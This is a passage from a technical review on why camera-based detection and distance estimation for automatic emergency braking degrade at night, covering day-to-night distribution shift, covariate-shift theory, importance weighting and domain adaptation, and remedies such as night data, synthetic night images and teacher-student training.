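This gives 3.3 frames for p = 0.95, 6.4 frames for p = 0.7 and 14 frames for p = 0.5. At 60 km/h, the extra frames add about 2.5 m of travel when p falls from 0.95 to 0.7, and about 9 m when it falls to 0.5. Real failures tend to occur in consecutive frames, for instance while a pedestrian crosses a dark patch between street lamps, so the formula is only a rough guide.

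Lowering the threshold at night would recover some of the missed frames, but it would also let through more reflections and patches of noise, which would cause more false activations.

### Separating the shift from the difficulty of night

A drop in a detector's score after dark doesn't show that its training was at fault, since a perfectly trained detector might also find night images harder. Separating the two causes takes three scores:

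- D, the day-trained model's score by day
- N, the day-trained model's score at night
- R, the night-trained reference model's score at night

The total loss is D − N, and it has two parts:

loss from the shift = R − N

loss from the difficulty of night = D − R

R and N come from the same night images, so the difference between them must come from the models. If the models have the same design and the same amount of training data, that difference measures the effect of training on daylight images instead of night images. D and R come from models that were each tested on the same kind of image they were trained on, so the difference between them reflects how much harder the night images are.

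Pavlitska and colleagues met these conditions. To develop each pair of detectors, they selected 27,971 day images and the same number of night images from BDD100K, a large collection of images from American roads. They then tested both detectors on 3,929 images of each kind. The scores below are mean average precision in percent, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one. "Pretrained" detectors were first trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

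| Detector | Day-trained, by day (D) | Day-trained, at night (N) | Night-trained, at night (R) | Loss from shift | Loss from night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny | 46.5 | 34.9 | 43.2 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| YOLOv7x | 59.5 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| YOLOv7x, pretrained | 60.5 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| YOLOv9c | 56.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| YOLOv9c, pretrained | 57.0 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
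| YOLOv9-E, pretrained | 59.5 | 51.2 | 53.4 | 2.1 | 6.1 |

The smallest detector had the largest performance drop from the day-to-night shift. Pretraining halved the drop for YOLOv9c but did not reduce it for YOLOv7x, so it is not a dependable remedy.

All eight night-trained detectors did worse by day than at night, which is further evidence that the shift is real. The pretrained YOLOv9c, for example, scored 52.1 at night and 47.2 by day. The day images can't have been harder in themselves, since the day-trained version scored 57.0 on them. The night-trained version scored lower in better light because it had learned from dark images.

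The split depends on the reference model. Pavlitska and colleagues also trained detectors on day and night images together, and these did better at night than detectors trained on night images alone. The pretrained YOLOv9c scored 54.4 with the combined training. With that score as R, the shift accounts for 4.7 points and the night for only 2.6, so the shift becomes the larger part. Some of the improvement may come from having twice as many images. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) calls the score of a detector trained on night images an "upper bound", but these results show that training on both day and night images can exceed it.

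*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) reports all three scores for pedestrian detection on EuroCity Persons, a set of street images from 31 European cities. Each score is a miss rate, the share of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over nine settings that allow between one false detection per hundred images and one per image. The reference model was the day-trained detector after further training on 4,000 night images.

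| Detector and pedestrians | Missed, day-trained, by day | Missed, day-trained, at night | Missed, after night training, at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestron, reasonably large and visible | 4% | 11% | 7% |
| YOLO26x, reasonably large and visible | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Pedestron, small | 10% | 17% | 11% |
| YOLO26x, small | 11% | 17% | 13% |
| Pedestron, partly hidden | 24% | 31% | 22% |
| YOLO26x, partly hidden | 22% | 36% | 28% |

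For clearly visible pedestrians, the shift and the night each account for about half of the increase. For pedestrians who appear small, most of whom are distant, the shift accounts for more. This matters for braking from high speed, because the car has to recognise pedestrians while they still appear small.

Pedestron's result for partly hidden pedestrians shows a weakness of the comparison. After night training, it missed fewer of them at night than the original detector had missed by day, so the calculated difficulty of night, D − R, is negative. Darkness doesn't make hidden people easier to find, so the night streets may have contained easier scenes, or night training may have improved the detector in general. Such explanations are always possible with D − R because it compares different images.

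Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, found that the shift caused a smaller share of the loss at night, again on BDD100K. Their day-trained detector scored 52.6 by day and 35.4 at night, while a detector trained on both day and night images scored 41.1 at night. By this measure, the shift caused 5.7 of the 17.2 points lost, or about a third.

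More training on daytime images can make a detector worse at night. Wang and colleagues tested a YOLOv11 detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs, and it scored 31.6 for cars on their night images. After further training on daytime images from the test field, it scored 16.6. The detector had adapted to the daylight as well as to the camera and the place. Brightening the night images with a separate network raised the score to 55.0, so the images still contained usable information. But that network was trained on paired images of the same test field, so it may do less well on unfamiliar roads.

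Traffic signs show the same pattern. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025), three models trained on daytime signs failed badly at night and recovered once their training included night images. The day and night signs came from different datasets, so lighting was probably not the only difference.

### A test in which night made no difference

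*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, contains an apparent exception. In its BDD100K test, a model had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, were present in an image. The model was correct 87.1 percent of the time on a mixture of day and other images, and 89.7 percent of the time on images taken at night, dawn or dusk.

However, about half of this model's 64,993 training images were taken outside daytime, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much performance a day-trained model loses at night. It does suggest that night need not make the task harder for a model trained on many night images.

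*WILDS* attributes its result to the task being easier than detection. A model can report that a car is present as soon as it recognises tail lights, a cue that pedestrians lack. Drawing an accurate box around the car is probably harder at night, and automatic braking depends on the box because the distance estimate relies on where the car's tyres meet the road.

The way the test counts correct answers may also have raised accuracy at night. If only 5 percent of images contain a bus, a model that always answers "no bus" is right 95 percent of the time. If some kinds of object are rarer on the road at night, accuracy would rise even if the model recognised them no better.

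Models can also fail in the dark when they only have to name objects, without drawing boxes around them. *SynDORBench* (2026) tested large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Many comfortably reached an F1 score of 0.8 by day, but none did at night. (F1 combines the share of objects found with the share of reports that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Larger models in the Gemma 3 family often did worse than smaller ones.

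### Distance estimates and large pretrained models

The three-score comparison is harder to apply to distance estimation, because darkness can interfere with both training and use. Monodepth2, a widely used network, learns from video without labelled distances. It estimates the distance of each point and uses the estimate to predict the next frame. Training then adjusts the network to reduce differences in brightness between the predicted and actual frames. This method assumes that a point keeps the same brightness from one frame to the next. At night the headlamps move with the car, so a patch of road brightens as the car approaches, and this change leads to misleading adjustments.

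*DASP* (2025) reports that Monodepth2 performed poorly at night even after retraining on night images. This may reflect a flaw in the training method as well as the difficulty of judging distance in the dark. Using the retrained network as the reference model would attribute errors from both causes to the difficulty of night, and so underestimate the shift.

*Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) estimates distance from camera and radar together, and one version of its model had an average error of 2.25 m at night, measured out to 80 m. If an error of that size makes a car travelling at 60 km/h start braking 2.25 m too late to stop, the car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h. The average covers whole scenes, so the error for a pedestrian could be larger or smaller. The test included only 587 night images, compared with 5,282 day images. Whether the model beat an earlier one at night depended on the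 random seed used in training, so small differences between methods at night are weak evidence that one is better.

*DepthDark* argues that pretraining on huge image collections, which cover far more than one set of daytime roads, has not solved the problem for Depth Anything and Depth Anything V2, two large vision models that estimate distance. According to the paper, their training did not model night scenes effectively.

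Darkness changes some of a model's features more than others. *PixIE* (2026) compared the features that several models compute for a clean image and for a dark, degraded version of it. In DINOv3, a model trained without labels, the deepest of the layers examined changed least. This suggests that its deeper, more abstract features depend less on brightness, although stable features don't guarantee an accurate distance estimate.

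Driving results show a more modest benefit. *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) used a large pretrained model to guide a system that locates objects in three dimensions. The guidance improved results during the day, in rain and at night, but helped less at night.

*OpenDepth* (2026) adapts an image-editing model to estimate depth. On night drives it produces clearer outlines of nearby objects than an earlier estimator designed for adverse conditions. However, it still separates very distant regions poorly, and in a few extremely dark scenes it assigns the sky a finite distance. It is also far too slow for emergency braking. On a powerful desktop graphics card, one version needs 0.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 60 km/h travels almost 12 m.

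## When does the same image call for the same braking distance by day and by night?

Cai and colleagues use day and night as an example of covariate shift, in which the images x change but P(y | x), the probability of each braking distance y given an image, does not. They conclude that P(y | x) should stay the same after dark because "the braking distance should be independent of the time of the day". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review for safety engineers, uses the same example. The claim that P(y | x) stays the same is roughly true for clear images. But the argument for it is faulty, and the claim can fail for dim or ambiguous images, which a braking system receives mostly at night.

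### Why the conclusion does not follow

A pedestrian 20 m away is still 20 m away when the sun goes down. That is a fact about one scene, whereas P(y | x) concerns all the scenes that could have produced the same image, and the share of them in which the obstacle is at each distance. Light affects which scenes produce which images. Bayes' rule shows how this changes the answer:

P(y | x, light) = P(x | y, light) × P(y | light) / P(x | light)

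Here P(x | y, light) is how often an obstacle at distance y produces image x in that light, and P(y | light) is how common that distance is in that light. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If distances are equally common by day and at night, P(x | y, light) must differ, because otherwise the distribution of images would not shift.

Suppose obstacles are equally likely to be at 20 m or 40 m, both by day and by night (these numbers are invented). By day, 1 in 1,000 obstacles at either distance appears as a faint grey blur, usually because the lens is dirty, so a blurred obstacle is equally likely to be at either distance. Headlamps light near obstacles much better than far ones, so at night the blur appears for 1 in 100 obstacles at 20 m and 9 in 100 at 40 m. The same blur then has a 90 percent chance of being an obstacle at 40 m. P(y | x) therefore changes between day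 and night, even though the distribution of distances stays the same.

An image x implies the same distribution over braking distances y by day and by night exactly when P(x | y, light) × P(y | light) changes by the same factor at every distance. For example, an image can be a thousand times rarer at night without changing that distribution, as long as it becomes a thousand times rarer at every distance, whether 20 m or 40 m.

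### What has to stay the same

The requirement is easiest to meet when the image fixes the distance. If the road is flat and the camera shows where a car's tyres touch it, the horizon formula leaves only one possible distance. P(x | y, light) is zero for all other distances, so no change in traffic can make them possible. This must hold both by day and by night, but an image that shows only part of a car because the rest is in darkness may fit several distances.

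The camera and its software must also turn scenes into images in the same way by day and by night. The lens and its height above the road don't change at sunset, but the processing can. In poor light, some sensors combine each two-by-two block of pixels into one, which halves the focal length measured in pixels. With the camera assumed earlier (1,000 pixels, 1.2 m above the road), tyres 30 pixels below the horizon are 40 m away at full resolution but only 20 m away after the pixels have been combined. Software that didn't correct for this would estimate every distance at twice its true value and brake late.

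If an image fits several distances, the mix of objects that produce it must stay the same too. Consider an image of two red lamps, 30 pixels apart, on a black background. A camera can record this by day in an unlit tunnel, and at night on any dark road. The lamps could belong to an ordinary car at 50 m or to a narrow vehicle, such as a quad bike, at 20 m:

- lamps 1.5 m apart at 50 m: 1.5 / 50 = 0.03 radians
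- lamps 0.6 m apart at 20 m: 0.6 / 20 = 0.03 radians

On this camera, 0.03 radians is 30 pixels. The height of the lamps in the image may not help either, because car lamps 0.8 m above the road and quad-bike lamps 1.04 m above it would both appear 8 pixels below the horizon.

If narrow vehicles make up 10 percent of such images by day and 30 percent at night, the probability that the vehicle is at 20 m rather than 50 m rises from 0.1 to 0.3, although the image is identical. A model trained on daytime images to minimise squared error would estimate 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47 m. The estimate that minimises squared error at night is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41 m. Neither estimate is much use for braking, because the vehicle is at either 20 m or 50 m.

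A controller that received the probabilities could do better, but only if they were accurate. For example, it might brake when the probability of a stationary vehicle within 22 m, the required braking distance at 60 km/h, exceeds 0.2. At night, it would then fail to brake if it used the daytime probability of 0.1 instead of the correct 0.3.

A few more frames would often distinguish the far pair of lamps from the near pair. At 60 km/h, the car moves 1.7 m closer to stationary lamps in a tenth of a second, which spreads the far pair by 1 pixel and the near pair by 2.7. If x is a short sequence instead of a single image, fewer distances fit it and the relation becomes more stable. However, using a sequence adds a short delay, and the software has to measure movements of a pixel or two in a noisy image.

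### Speed and grip

So far y has been the obstacle distance. If y is instead the required braking distance, the claim is much weaker, because that distance depends on things a single image barely shows. Photographs taken on the same stretch of road from cars travelling at 40 km/h and 100 km/h can look identical, but the required distances are 11 m and 57 m. A model that predicted the required distance from the image alone would have to rely on the speeds typical in its training data. If people drove faster at night, its predictions would be too short.

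Grip causes the same problem. At 60 km/h, a drop in deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s² raises the required distance from about 22 m to 33 m (5.0 m during the 0.3 s delay and 27.8 m while braking).

Cold, damp asphalt may look much like dry asphalt in the headlamps. If a car on the damp surface recognises a stationary obstacle 22 m ahead, it will hit the obstacle at about 37 km/h, even though 22 m was enough to stop in the dry conditions it was trained on.

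Hodge and colleagues describe a similar distinction for systems that learn by trial and error. A switch from day to night changes what such a system observes, while a change in tyre friction changes the effects of its actions.

An emergency braking system should therefore estimate only the obstacle distance from images, and calculate the required braking distance from measured speed and grip. The system built by Cai and colleagues already takes speed as a separate input, but not grip, which is harder to measure because the limit can be detected mainly when the tyres start to slip. Always assuming poor grip would prevent some late braking but cause more false activations. A car that assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s² on a road that allowed 8 would start braking 10 m, or 0.6 s, earlier than necessary.

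Causal direction gives a more general reason to divide the work this way. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between predicting an effect from its cause and predicting a cause from its effect. Speed and grip cause the required braking distance, and the physics of stopping doesn't depend on how often roads are wet, so there is good reason to expect covariate shift here. A rainy month makes poor grip more common, but the required distance for a given speed and grip stays the same.

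Estimating distance from an image is what Schölkopf and colleagues call an anticausal problem, because the obstacle's distance helps cause the image and the model has to infer the distance from the image. Their example is a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the shape on the page. In such problems, it is natural to expect P(x | y) to stay the same and P(y | x) to change whenever some answers become more common. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) therefore concludes that covariate shift should hold only in the causal direction. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) observes that many classifiers also predict causes from effects.

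Darkness is an even harder case because it also changes P(x | y). The causal argument therefore supports neither covariate shift nor target shift between day and night, so assuming either one requires other evidence.

### A stable relation that the model never saw

Even if P(y | x) never differs between day and night, that helps a day-trained model only if there is support overlap, meaning that the images it receives at night could also have occurred by day. If a night image could never occur by day, the daytime P(y | x) is undefined for that image. It therefore can't conflict with the nighttime P(y | x), but the training data contain no examples from which to learn the right braking distance.

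Cai and colleagues' claim is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The right braking distance for an image can differ between day and night when both produce that image, as with the two lamps. If they never produce the same image, one relation between image and braking distance can cover both, but a model trained on daytime images has to extrapolate to night-time ones.

The horizon formula shows how such a guess can go wrong. With the same camera, the distance to an obstacle is always 1,200 / x metres, where x is the number of pixels between the horizon and the obstacle's bottom edge. Suppose an engineer uses obstacles 10 to 20 m away, for which x is between 60 and 120, to train a model that can learn only straight lines. The line 30 − x/6 is never wrong by more than 1.8 m in that range. But when x is 30, the line gives 25 m, and the obstacle is 40 m away.

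The true relation never changed. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a learner with limited data may still choose a simple function that fits where training inputs were common but not where the new ones are. A neural network can learn far more than straight lines, but the difficulty remains because many different curves fit the training examples, and the examples don't determine which of them is right elsewhere.

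Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four relationships between the training and test supports: the two may match exactly, the training support may be wider, the test support may be wider, or they may overlap only in part. Day-to-night shift probably belongs to the last case. Tunnels and dusk give a daytime collection some dark images, but few that resemble a pedestrian lit only by headlamps on a country road. The researchers also point out that existing statistical tests for a shift can't establish whether the support has changed, because they give a positive result whether or not it has.

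### Giving more weight to the darkest daytime images

Where the supports do overlap, an engineer can make the daytime collection resemble the night by counting its darker images more heavily. This is importance weighting. If p(x) is the density of an image in training and q(x) its density in use, each training example receives the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

An image three times as common at night as in training gets a weight of three. If P(y | x) is stable and the support of the training distribution includes every image that can occur at night, the weighted average error on the training distribution equals the average error at night. The weights don't depend on the braking distances, so the engineer can estimate them from unlabelled night images.

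Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that, with very large samples, the weights are the best choice if the model is too simple to express the true relation. If the model can express it, ordinary unweighted training is best.

The straight line is too simple a model. If the training set included a few obstacles at 40 m, raising their weight would make the line more accurate there but less accurate at 10 m. A model of the form a/x, with a to be learned, would not need reweighting. It would learn a = 1,200 from near obstacles and be right at every distance. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, argues more generally that the correct parameters have the lowest expected loss for each input, so they also have the lowest average loss for any mixture of inputs. Storkey, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009),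 edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, likewise concludes that covariate shift is no problem for a model that describes the true relation.

Even for a model that is too simple, weighting has a cost. Kanamori and Shimodaira, in the same book, show that the weights remove the bias but tend to make the estimate vary more from one training set to another. A standard way to express the loss is the effective sample size:

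(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 100 of 10,000 labelled daytime images are dark, and 90 percent of images on a given night are dark, each dark daytime image gets a weight of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 and each bright one a weight of about 0.1. The effective sample size is about 120, so the 10,000 images provide little more information about night driving than the 100 dark ones alone.

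*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) confirms that existing methods can do poorly when the ratios are large or the supports don't match. Its alternative weights both the training and the test examples, which gives a considerably larger effective sample size. This reduces the problem of extreme weights, but it can't supply braking distances for kinds of image that nobody labelled.

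Weighting is misleading if part of the night distribution lies outside the training support. Fang and colleagues prove that the weighted training error is then lower than the true error for every possible model, because the missing images contribute nothing to the weighted error. If 40 percent of night images have no daytime counterpart, a model could be wrong on all of them and still have an excellent weighted score. The method Fang and colleagues propose adds labelled examples from the missing region, so it requires some labelled night images.

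Deep networks raise two further problems. An engineer can't usefully compare the densities of raw images pixel by pixel, and needs features that summarise them. But the network that would supply those features is the one to be trained using the weights. In earlier work, Fang and others alternate between training the network and re-estimating the weights as the features improve.

The weights may also lose their effect during training. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports experiments in which small networks sorted photographs into two classes and the shift was in how common each class was. Weighting had a strong effect early in training, but the effect then faded. A plausible reason is that a flexible network eventually fits nearly every training example, and an error of almost zero remains almost zero whatever its weight. Penalising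 large network parameters restored some of the effect, though only when the training data were balanced. These small experiments tested a different kind of shift, so they are a reason for caution but don't prove that weighting fails for night driving.

### How large can the night-time error be?

A well-known bound, from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, doesn't assume covariate shift. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an obstacle is within the required braking distance. Apart from a term for limited samples, it is

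error at night ≤ error by day + d/2 + λ

The term d measures how different day and night images are for the models under consideration. Any two of these models disagree on some fraction of day images and some fraction of night images, and d is twice the largest difference between these fractions across all pairs of models. An engineer can estimate d from unlabelled images.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined day and night error that any available model achieves. If it is large, no available model does well both by day and by night, so training by day can't be expected to produce one that works at night. Estimating λ requires labelled night images. If the daytime error is 2 percent, d/2 is 10 percent and λ is 3 percent, the night error is at most 15 percent.

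For cameras, d is likely to be very large. Suppose one model never brakes and another brakes whenever the image is dark. Their outputs always match by day and always differ at night. Any large neural network could represent either model, so d reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error of 100 percent at night.

This makes the bound useless as a guarantee, but the model may still work. The day-trained detectors that Pavlitska and colleagues tested lost between 7 and 12 points of average precision at night, a serious loss but far from total failure. The bound has to hold for the worst relation consistent with the theory's assumptions, and conditions on real roads are usually less severe.

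Assuming covariate shift gives a different bound, which Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, presents:

error at night ≤ error by day / C

C is the lowest value of p(x) / q(x) for any image that can occur at night. If some night image is a hundred times rarer in training than at night, C is at most 0.01, and the bound allows a 10 percent error at night when the error by day is 0.1 percent. If some night image never occurs in training, C is zero and gives no bound on the error at night. Ben-David calls a lower limit on this ratio a strong assumption and says that learning the ratio may take unrealistically large samples.

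Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that no algorithm can avoid these difficulties in general without labelled examples from the new conditions. They consider three assumptions: the unlabelled inputs are similar in both conditions, one available model does well in both, and covariate shift holds. If either of the first two is missing, the other two assumptions together don't guarantee success. They therefore call the covariate shift assumption "rather weak".

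Two imaginary cities illustrate why. Their daytime images and distances are identical, and so are their unlabelled night images, which include many pale smudges. In one city the smudges are pedestrians 20 m away, and in the other they are signs 60 m away. The smudges never appear by day, so P(y | x) is stable in both cities. But an algorithm receives the same data from each, so it must produce the same model for both, and that model will be wrong about the smudges in at least one of them. A few labelled smudges would be enough to distinguish the two cities.

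Ben-David and colleagues also prove that importance weighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data. An engineer without labelled night images can't tell which of the two tasks they are facing.

### Making day and night look alike to the network

The bound from *A theory of learning from different domains* suggests that if d is large because day and night images differ, an engineer could also train the network to convert both into features with the same distribution. A common method is to train a second network to tell day features from night features, while training the first to make them indistinguishable. The distance estimate then relies only on features that are similar by day and by night.

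Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which this goes as badly as possible. Their two conditions can stand for day and night, and the correct answer is either 1 (brake) or 0 (don't):

| | Input | Brake if the input is | After matching | Brake if the feature is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | evenly spread from −1 to 0 | above −1/2 | evenly spread from 0 to 1 | above 1/2 |
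| Night | evenly spread from 1 to 2 | below 3/2 | evenly spread from 0 to 1 | below 1/2 |

Before matching, the rule "brake only if the input is between −1/2 and 3/2" is always correct, both by day and by night. Matching adds 1 to every day input and subtracts 1 from every night input. This makes the two distributions identical, but each matched input now calls for opposite decisions by day and by night. Any decision a model makes for that input is right in one condition and wrong in the other, so its day and night error rates always add up to 100 percent.

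Brightness could cause a similar reversal on the road. In daytime haze, distant objects look paler, so a darker object is often nearer, whereas in the headlamp beam a brighter object is often nearer. Suppose a network used brightness as a cue for distance and rescaled it until the day and night distributions matched. A low value would then often indicate a near object by day and a distant one at night. The same relation between image and braking distance may therefore hold day and night for the original images but not for the rescaled features.

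Reversals this complete are surely rare, and matching can help. Lengyel and colleagues' classifier became 7 points more accurate at night when its inputs were normalised with statistics from the test images, a mild form of matching. But even without a reversal, matching causes errors if the share of images that call for braking differs between day and night. Suppose that share is 10 percent by day and 30 percent at night. If the day and night features match perfectly, the model brakes in the same share of images in both conditions. That share can't equal both 10 and 30 percent, so the model's daytime and night error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

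Zhao and colleagues proved a general, looser limit of this kind and found signs of the effect in experiments on handwritten and photographed digits. Accuracy on the new digits rose within the first ten training steps and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original digits kept improving. An engineer who tracked only daytime accuracy could miss a similar decline at night.

Some of the same researchers later proposed a remedy in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Their method matches features separately for each correct answer and uses weights to correct for how common each answer is. For a braking system, obstacles at 20 m would need similar features by day and at night, as would obstacles at 40 m. The method did much better than ordinary matching when the frequencies of the answers differed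 greatly. It still assumes that such features exist, and an engineer can't confirm that for night driving without knowing the distances in some night images.

### When covariate shift is a good approximation

None of these results makes covariate shift a foolish assumption. They show that it can fail and that it guarantees little by itself. For a clear image, the error it introduces may be tiny. Return to the two lamps, where the probability of the nearer distance rose from 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose the image also shows the tyres, in a position 1,000 times as likely for a car at 50 m as for a quad bike at 20 m. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the nearer distance becomes

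- by day: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1,000) = 0.01 percent
- at night: 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1,000) = 0.04 percent

It is still about four times as high at night, but no sensible controller would act differently.

Detector experiments give some indirect support. In tests by Pavlitska and colleagues, detectors trained on day and night images together did better at night than those trained on night images alone. If similar images needed very different answers by day and by night, adding daytime images should have made the detectors worse at night. One model can evidently work reasonably well in both conditions, so λ is probably modest for finding objects. However, the scores are averaged over many kinds of object and measure the accuracy of boxes, not distances, so a change that affected only a few ambiguous images could easily go unnoticed.

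An engineer can check the assumption with a modest number of labelled night images, by finding day and night images that the perception model represents the same way and comparing their measured distances. If the distances differ systematically, training on more daytime images won't correct the error.

The check is most useful for distant obstacles on unlit, high-speed roads. At 57 m, the distance a car needs to stop from 100 km/h, a person 1.7 m tall is only 30 pixels high in the assumed camera's image.

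## Can training data, adaptation or other sensors close the night-time gap?

Better training can recover only the part of the performance lost at night that comes from the mismatch between day and night images. The rest is lost because night images lack some of the information needed, and capturing that information takes more light or a different sensor.

### Labelled night images

The most direct remedy is to record images at night, label the objects in them with boxes by hand, and add them to the training set. If night images are still rare, engineers can sample them more often during training. When 10 percent of the images are from night, sampling each of them nine times as often as each day image makes the mixture even. But repetition adds no new pedestrians, so the detector may memorise the few in the night images.

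Labels for night images are also less reliable. Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *2PCNet* that poor light makes these images hard to annotate. If an annotator misses a pedestrian in a dark patch, the detector is trained to treat that patch as empty.

A few hundred labelled night images help a lot when added to daytime training data. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander, 2025) tested detectors on night images from ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in darkness and bad weather. A detector trained on 2,975 daytime images from another dataset had a mean average precision of 19.7. One trained on 400 ACDC night images scored 24.6, and one trained on both sets scored 37.2. The datasets also differ in camera and location, so lighting doesn't account for the whole improvement.

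Since night-trained detectors tend to do worse during the day, another option is to use two detectors. *TTA-DAME* (2025) uses a classifier to distinguish day from night and sends night images to a separate night detector. Darkened daytime images were enough to train the classifier. Dusk is harder to handle this way because neither detector may suit it.

### Making night images out of daytime ones

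The easiest alternative to collecting night images is to alter daytime ones. Kennerley and colleagues' procedure, NightAug, randomly changes brightness and contrast and adds noise, blur and artificial glare. It also leaves random patches unaltered to imitate uneven lighting. Adding NightAug to their training method raised average precision at night only slightly, from 45.2 to 45.8. A darkened daytime photograph still contains shadows cast by the sun, and the light in it doesn't fade with distance as a headlamp beam does.

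Image translation uses a generative network to turn day images into night images, often while a second network learns to distinguish the results from real night images. The detector then trains on the converted images with the original bounding boxes, which are correct only if the conversion doesn't move, remove or add any objects.

*Bridging Day and Night* shows that day-to-night image translators often add tail lights and traffic signals to empty background, because lights make an image look more like night. These invented objects have no bounding boxes, so training on them teaches the detector to ignore real ones. On BDD100K, a detector trained on day images scored 13.75 at night, and adding images from CycleGAN, an older translator, lowered the score to 13.16. The paper's own method, which penalises objects that appear outside the original boxes, scored 17.40, close to the 17.86 of a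 detector trained on real night images. For traffic lights, however, the method scored 8.55, compared with 11.93 for that detector.

George and colleagues tested day-to-night image translation for pedestrian detection. Their translator, Contrastive-SDXL, is trained with a fixed detector that checks whether pedestrians remain recognisable and in the right place. They converted 4,266 daytime images to night with it and with two other translators, then continued training the day-trained Pedestron detector separately on each set. The table shows the share of pedestrians it then missed in real night images.

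| Further training | All pedestrians | Small | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 31% |
| InstructPix2Pix images | 37% | 31% | 46% |
| CycleGAN-Turbo images | 21% | 18% | 31% |
| Contrastive-SDXL images | 16% | 14% | 25% |
| Contrastive-SDXL images and about 850 real night images | 14% | 11% | 23% |
| 4,000 real night images | 14% | 11% | 22% |

With the synthetic images, about 850 labelled night images were nearly as useful as 4,000. The benefit was smaller for YOLO26x, which missed 19 percent of pedestrians without further training and 18 percent with synthetic images alone. Without the check on pedestrians, it missed 19.8 percent, slightly more than with no further training. George and colleagues didn't train a detector on the original daytime versions of the 4,266 images, so some of the gain may come from the additional street scenes.

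Image translation could also harm distance estimates. *UniDA3D* (2026), which adapts a 3D object detector, warns that translated images may distort an object's shape and make the original labels less accurate. Moving a distant pedestrian's feet by one pixel would noticeably change the distance estimate.

None of these experiments measured braking. A detector that misses 14 percent of pedestrians instead of 20 percent won't necessarily stop a car sooner, because the extra detections might be of people outside the car's path or too intermittent for the tracker to confirm.

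### Learning from unlabelled night images

Unlabelled night images are cheap, since any car with a camera can record them. Teacher-student training uses one copy of the detector, the teacher, to label them for another copy, the student. The basic procedure, with the settings from *2PCNet*, is as follows:

1. Train the student on labelled daytime images, here for 50,000 steps.
2. Copy the student's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to the teacher.
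3. Run the teacher on a night image and keep only the detections above a confidence threshold of 0.8. These are the pseudo-labels.
4. Train the student on the night image with its pseudo-labels and on daytime images with their real labels. The night error counts 0.3 times as much as the daytime error.
5. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's and return to step 3.

The update in step 5 is a running average:

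new teacher weight = 0.9996 × old teacher weight + 0.0004 × student weight

One bad batch of images therefore has almost no effect on the teacher, but averaging doesn't protect against recurring errors. After 5,000 steps, the original weights contribute only 14 percent (0.9996^5,000) of the teacher's weights. The rest comes from the student, which has been learning from the teacher's labels.

The threshold in step 3 can remove the very pedestrians the method is supposed to help with. Suppose a night image shows three people (the scores are invented):

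| Pedestrian | Teacher's confidence | Pseudo-label? | What the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a street lamp, 15 m away | 0.93 | Yes | Pedestrian |
| In a dark coat, 25 m away | 0.74 | No | Background |
| In a dark coat, 45 m away | 0.35 | No | Background |

Ordinary detector training treats everything outside the boxes as background, so the student learns to ignore the two people in dark coats. Its confidence in similar pedestrians falls, and the running average passes the change on to the teacher. Someone who scored 0.82 before may now score 0.78 and lose their label too. A lower threshold would preserve more of these labels but would also label more reflections as pedestrians.

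Kennerley and colleagues found that this process can make a detector worse than one that never trained on night images. On BDD100K, the basic method scored 31.7 at night, compared with 41.1 for the day-trained detector. It did well at first, then declined rapidly. Three published variants scored between 34.6 and 38.5 overall and between 42.3 and 46.5 for pedestrians, compared with the day-trained detector's 50.0 for pedestrians. The teachers missed dark and small objects and came to assign high confidence to false detections.

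*2PCNet* keeps low-confidence detections in training. The student proposes regions that might contain an object, and the teacher scores all of them, including those that fall below the threshold. The student then learns to match these scores, with more weight on the confident ones. A pedestrian with a score of 0.35 is therefore still treated as a possible pedestrian instead of as background. This change alone raised the benchmark score from 31.7 to 45.2.

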